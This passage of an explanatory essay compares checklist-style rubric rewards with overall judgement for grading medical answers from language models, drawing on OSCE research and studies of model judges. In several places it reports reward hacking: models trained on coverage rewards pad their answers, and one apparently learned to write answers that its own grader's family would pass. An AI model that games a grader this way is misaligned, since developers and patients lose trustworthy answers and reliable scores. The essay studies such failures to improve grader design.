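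Further groups played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the model had been right. In the first 20 rounds, the model was confidently wrong five times for one group and needlessly doubtful five times for another. The model's wording was accurate in the remaining rounds, but people who had seen false confidence made the right choice in only 86% of them, compared with 98% for people who had seen false doubt. By this measure, a grader that pushes a model towards overconfidence does more lasting harm than one that lets through a few unnecessary hedges.

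The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that bilingual speakers were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Models also hedged more in Japanese, so the speakers may have expected hedges. A grader that applied English standards could mark a normal Japanese answer as evasive.

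Length can mislead readers even when the wording is neutral. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and rewording the explanations to reflect the models' own confidence narrowed that gap. A reader's satisfaction with a long answer is therefore weak evidence that the length was justified.

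### The same argument in medical examinations

Medical schools have argued about checklists for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move between rooms and examine actors who play patients. An examiner may tick off each required question or action, give a global rating of the whole performance, or do both.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, tested checklists and global ratings on 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors. Each person carried out two 15-minute interviews. The practising doctors got significantly higher global ratings than the other groups but significantly lower checklist scores.

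A likely reason is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions. Once a few answers point to an explanation, they pursue it and skip questions that can't change the diagnosis. On a checklist, those skipped questions count as failures. A student who suspects the examiner has a checklist therefore has good reason to ask everything, just as training a model on coverage encourages it to list fourteen conditions.

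The study doesn't prove that the global ratings were right. The groups didn't differ significantly in diagnostic accuracy, either two minutes into the interviews or at the end. The conclusion depends on assuming that more experienced doctors are better, and an examiner might have rewarded a confident manner.

Later results are mixed. *Analytic global OSCE ratings are sensitive to level of training* (Hodges and McIlroy, 2003) found that senior students got higher global ratings than junior ones in a ten-station examination. But the 1999 study used only two psychiatry interviews, and Wood and Pugh (2020) doubted that its result applied more widely. In *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?*, they analysed 27 stations taken by trainees in internal medicine. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings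 rose while checklist scores didn't at only one. Their trainees were one to four years into specialist training, a narrower range than from student to practising doctor, so the reversal could still appear among experts.

Global ratings also have biases. An examiner who likes a candidate's manner may rate everything else more generously, a bias called the halo effect. The previous candidate also affects the rating. In an experiment published in *JAMA*, Yeates and colleagues (2012) had senior doctors rate videos of borderline trainees. Doctors who had just watched good performances gave lower ratings than those who had just watched poor ones. A systematic review of 45 studies by Ilgen and colleagues (2015) found that examiners agreed about equally well using checklists or global ratings, but that global ratings were more consistent from station to station.

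A badly written checklist can therefore penalise expertise, but writing it well can avoid this. A candidate sits an examination only a few times, whereas a model in training produces many thousands of answers and adjusts to whatever scores well. A small flaw that hardly affects the ranking of candidates could therefore have a large effect on a model.

### Are rubric-free judges any better?

Much of the evidence against coverage rewards comes from judges that work without a rubric, and these might just score short answers higher. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such judges reversed the rubric's verdict, but they had told the judges to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, accurate one. Although sensible for medicine, this rule decides in advance part of what the comparison was meant to test.

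Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main results, then repeated some comparisons with a different judging prompt. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model to the untrained one, whose answers averaged 2,432 characters. The three variants in the lower rows keep FORK's formula but measure precision differently.

| Training reward | Characters | First prompt | Second prompt |
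|---|---|---|---|
| FORK | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |
| Grader's overall preference | 3,584 | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| FORK, with necessity judged directly | 4,312 | 44.0% | 84.6% |
| FORK, with new precision criteria at each step | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |
| FORK, with precision criteria written before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |

The models with the longest answers did worst under the first prompt, but the model with the longest answers of all did best under the second. All five models beat the untrained one under the second prompt, while only two did under the first. Ryu and colleagues didn't publish second-prompt results for the ordinary coverage reward, so its 3.1% win rate might also have been much higher under that prompt.

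Judges from different model families can disagree just as sharply, as they did about the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the model trained on coverage, while GPT-5.6-luna favoured the untrained model. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90.3% of the comparisons with a clear winner, but it had no stable preference in 134 of the 300 comparisons, so it chose the untrained model in only about half of the total.

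The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro separate questions about the same science answers. Among the pairs where it preferred the trained model, it rated that model's answers free of repetition and unhelpful material no more than 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently detected the extra material but still favored the more complete answers. The two judges may therefore disagree more about how much extra material a reader should accept for a fuller answer than about what the answers contain. The acceptable amount could reasonably differ between a researcher surveying a field and a patient in pain.

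A preference for shorter answers is unlikely to explain the whole decline in medicine. A judge that simply favored shorter answers would have rejected the longer science answers, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted them. It still preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of decided medical comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in nearly all of them.

Graders can be biased toward longer answers or shorter ones. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the older worry that model judges reward longer answers, and reports that judges resisted this and other biases better when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Fein and colleagues found the opposite bias in several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length. On school mathematics problems, these models sometimes ranked a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one.

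A judge related to the training grader can also miss much of the damage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Doubao-lite came from the same family as the grader that supplied the reward. Training on coverage lowered the score on physicians' criteria by 8.2 points when Doubao-lite was the judge and by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was. Doubao-lite accepted what DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in 27.5% of the verdicts on the untrained model's answers and in about 45% of those on the trained model's. Training had apparently taught the model to write answers that this family of graders would pass.

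### What physicians add

Physicians can say which faults matter to a patient, and comparing a model's verdicts with theirs shows how far to trust the model. Researchers usually measure agreement with a form of the F1 score that gives equal weight to two groups of criteria, those that people judged met and those they judged unmet. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts with physicians' on HealthBench.

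| Theme of the criteria | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Average physician |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Asking for missing context | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Hedging | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Complex responses | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| All 34 criteria | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The model nearly matched the average physician overall, but the physicians didn't agree closely with one another. Both were weakest on complex responses, the HealthBench theme that tests whether an answer gives a suitable amount of detail. This fits Ryu and colleagues' finding that necessity is hard to judge, and suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to models.

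Narrower criteria produce better agreement. Zhao and colleagues compared their automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 verdicts. The grader scored 0.930 against the physicians' majority verdict, and the physicians averaged 0.904 against a reference based on their colleagues' verdicts. Agreement was highest for calculations, where the grader scored 0.968, and lowest for whether an answer had applied evidence correctly to the patient, where the grader scored 0.848 and the physicians 0.801. All the answers came from one model, so the grader might do worse on answers from a model that had learned to exploit it.

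Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of three frontier models against medical and science experts, with about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.81. In a separate check, each model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the models may make the same mistakes, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts would be.

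All of these checks concern single criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues, Ryu and colleagues, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* relied on models to compare whole answers from before and after training. A blind comparison by physicians would test the central claim more directly. Each pair of answers would need several physicians, since they often disagree, and the comparison should include both patients who need long answers and patients who need short ones. Otherwise, a physician who preferred brevity could seem to have detected padding.

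### Whole answers or separate items

Overall judgement is better suited to assessing proportion. Graders who judge the whole answer can account for a buried warning, a misleading order or too many minor points, even if no criterion covers them. They also agree more about whole answers than about single sentences, and as a training reward, overall judgement worked almost as well as FORK.

It is hard to tell why a grader reached an overall verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 53,447 mistaken verdicts by type because each concerned one written criterion. A grader that gives only an overall preference might be rewarding confident wording or penalizing length, and a developer would have to edit the answers and grade them again to find out.

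Separate items also give a model more to learn from in training. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into a single pass-or-fail group, the answers within about two thirds of the sets all received the same reward, which teaches a model nothing. Graded marks or comparisons between answers would reduce this problem, but they would bring back the biases of overall judgement.

The evidence favours using separate items only for content that the patient needs whatever else the answer says, and judging proportion through an overall comparison. The judges should come from more than one model family, and developers should check that their verdicts hold when the prompt changes. For the chest-pain patient, the required items might be the most likely cause and the heart attack warning. Answer A could score well with a judge biased towards short answers, but it would fail the heart attack item. Answer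 B would mention heart attack but probably lose the overall comparison.
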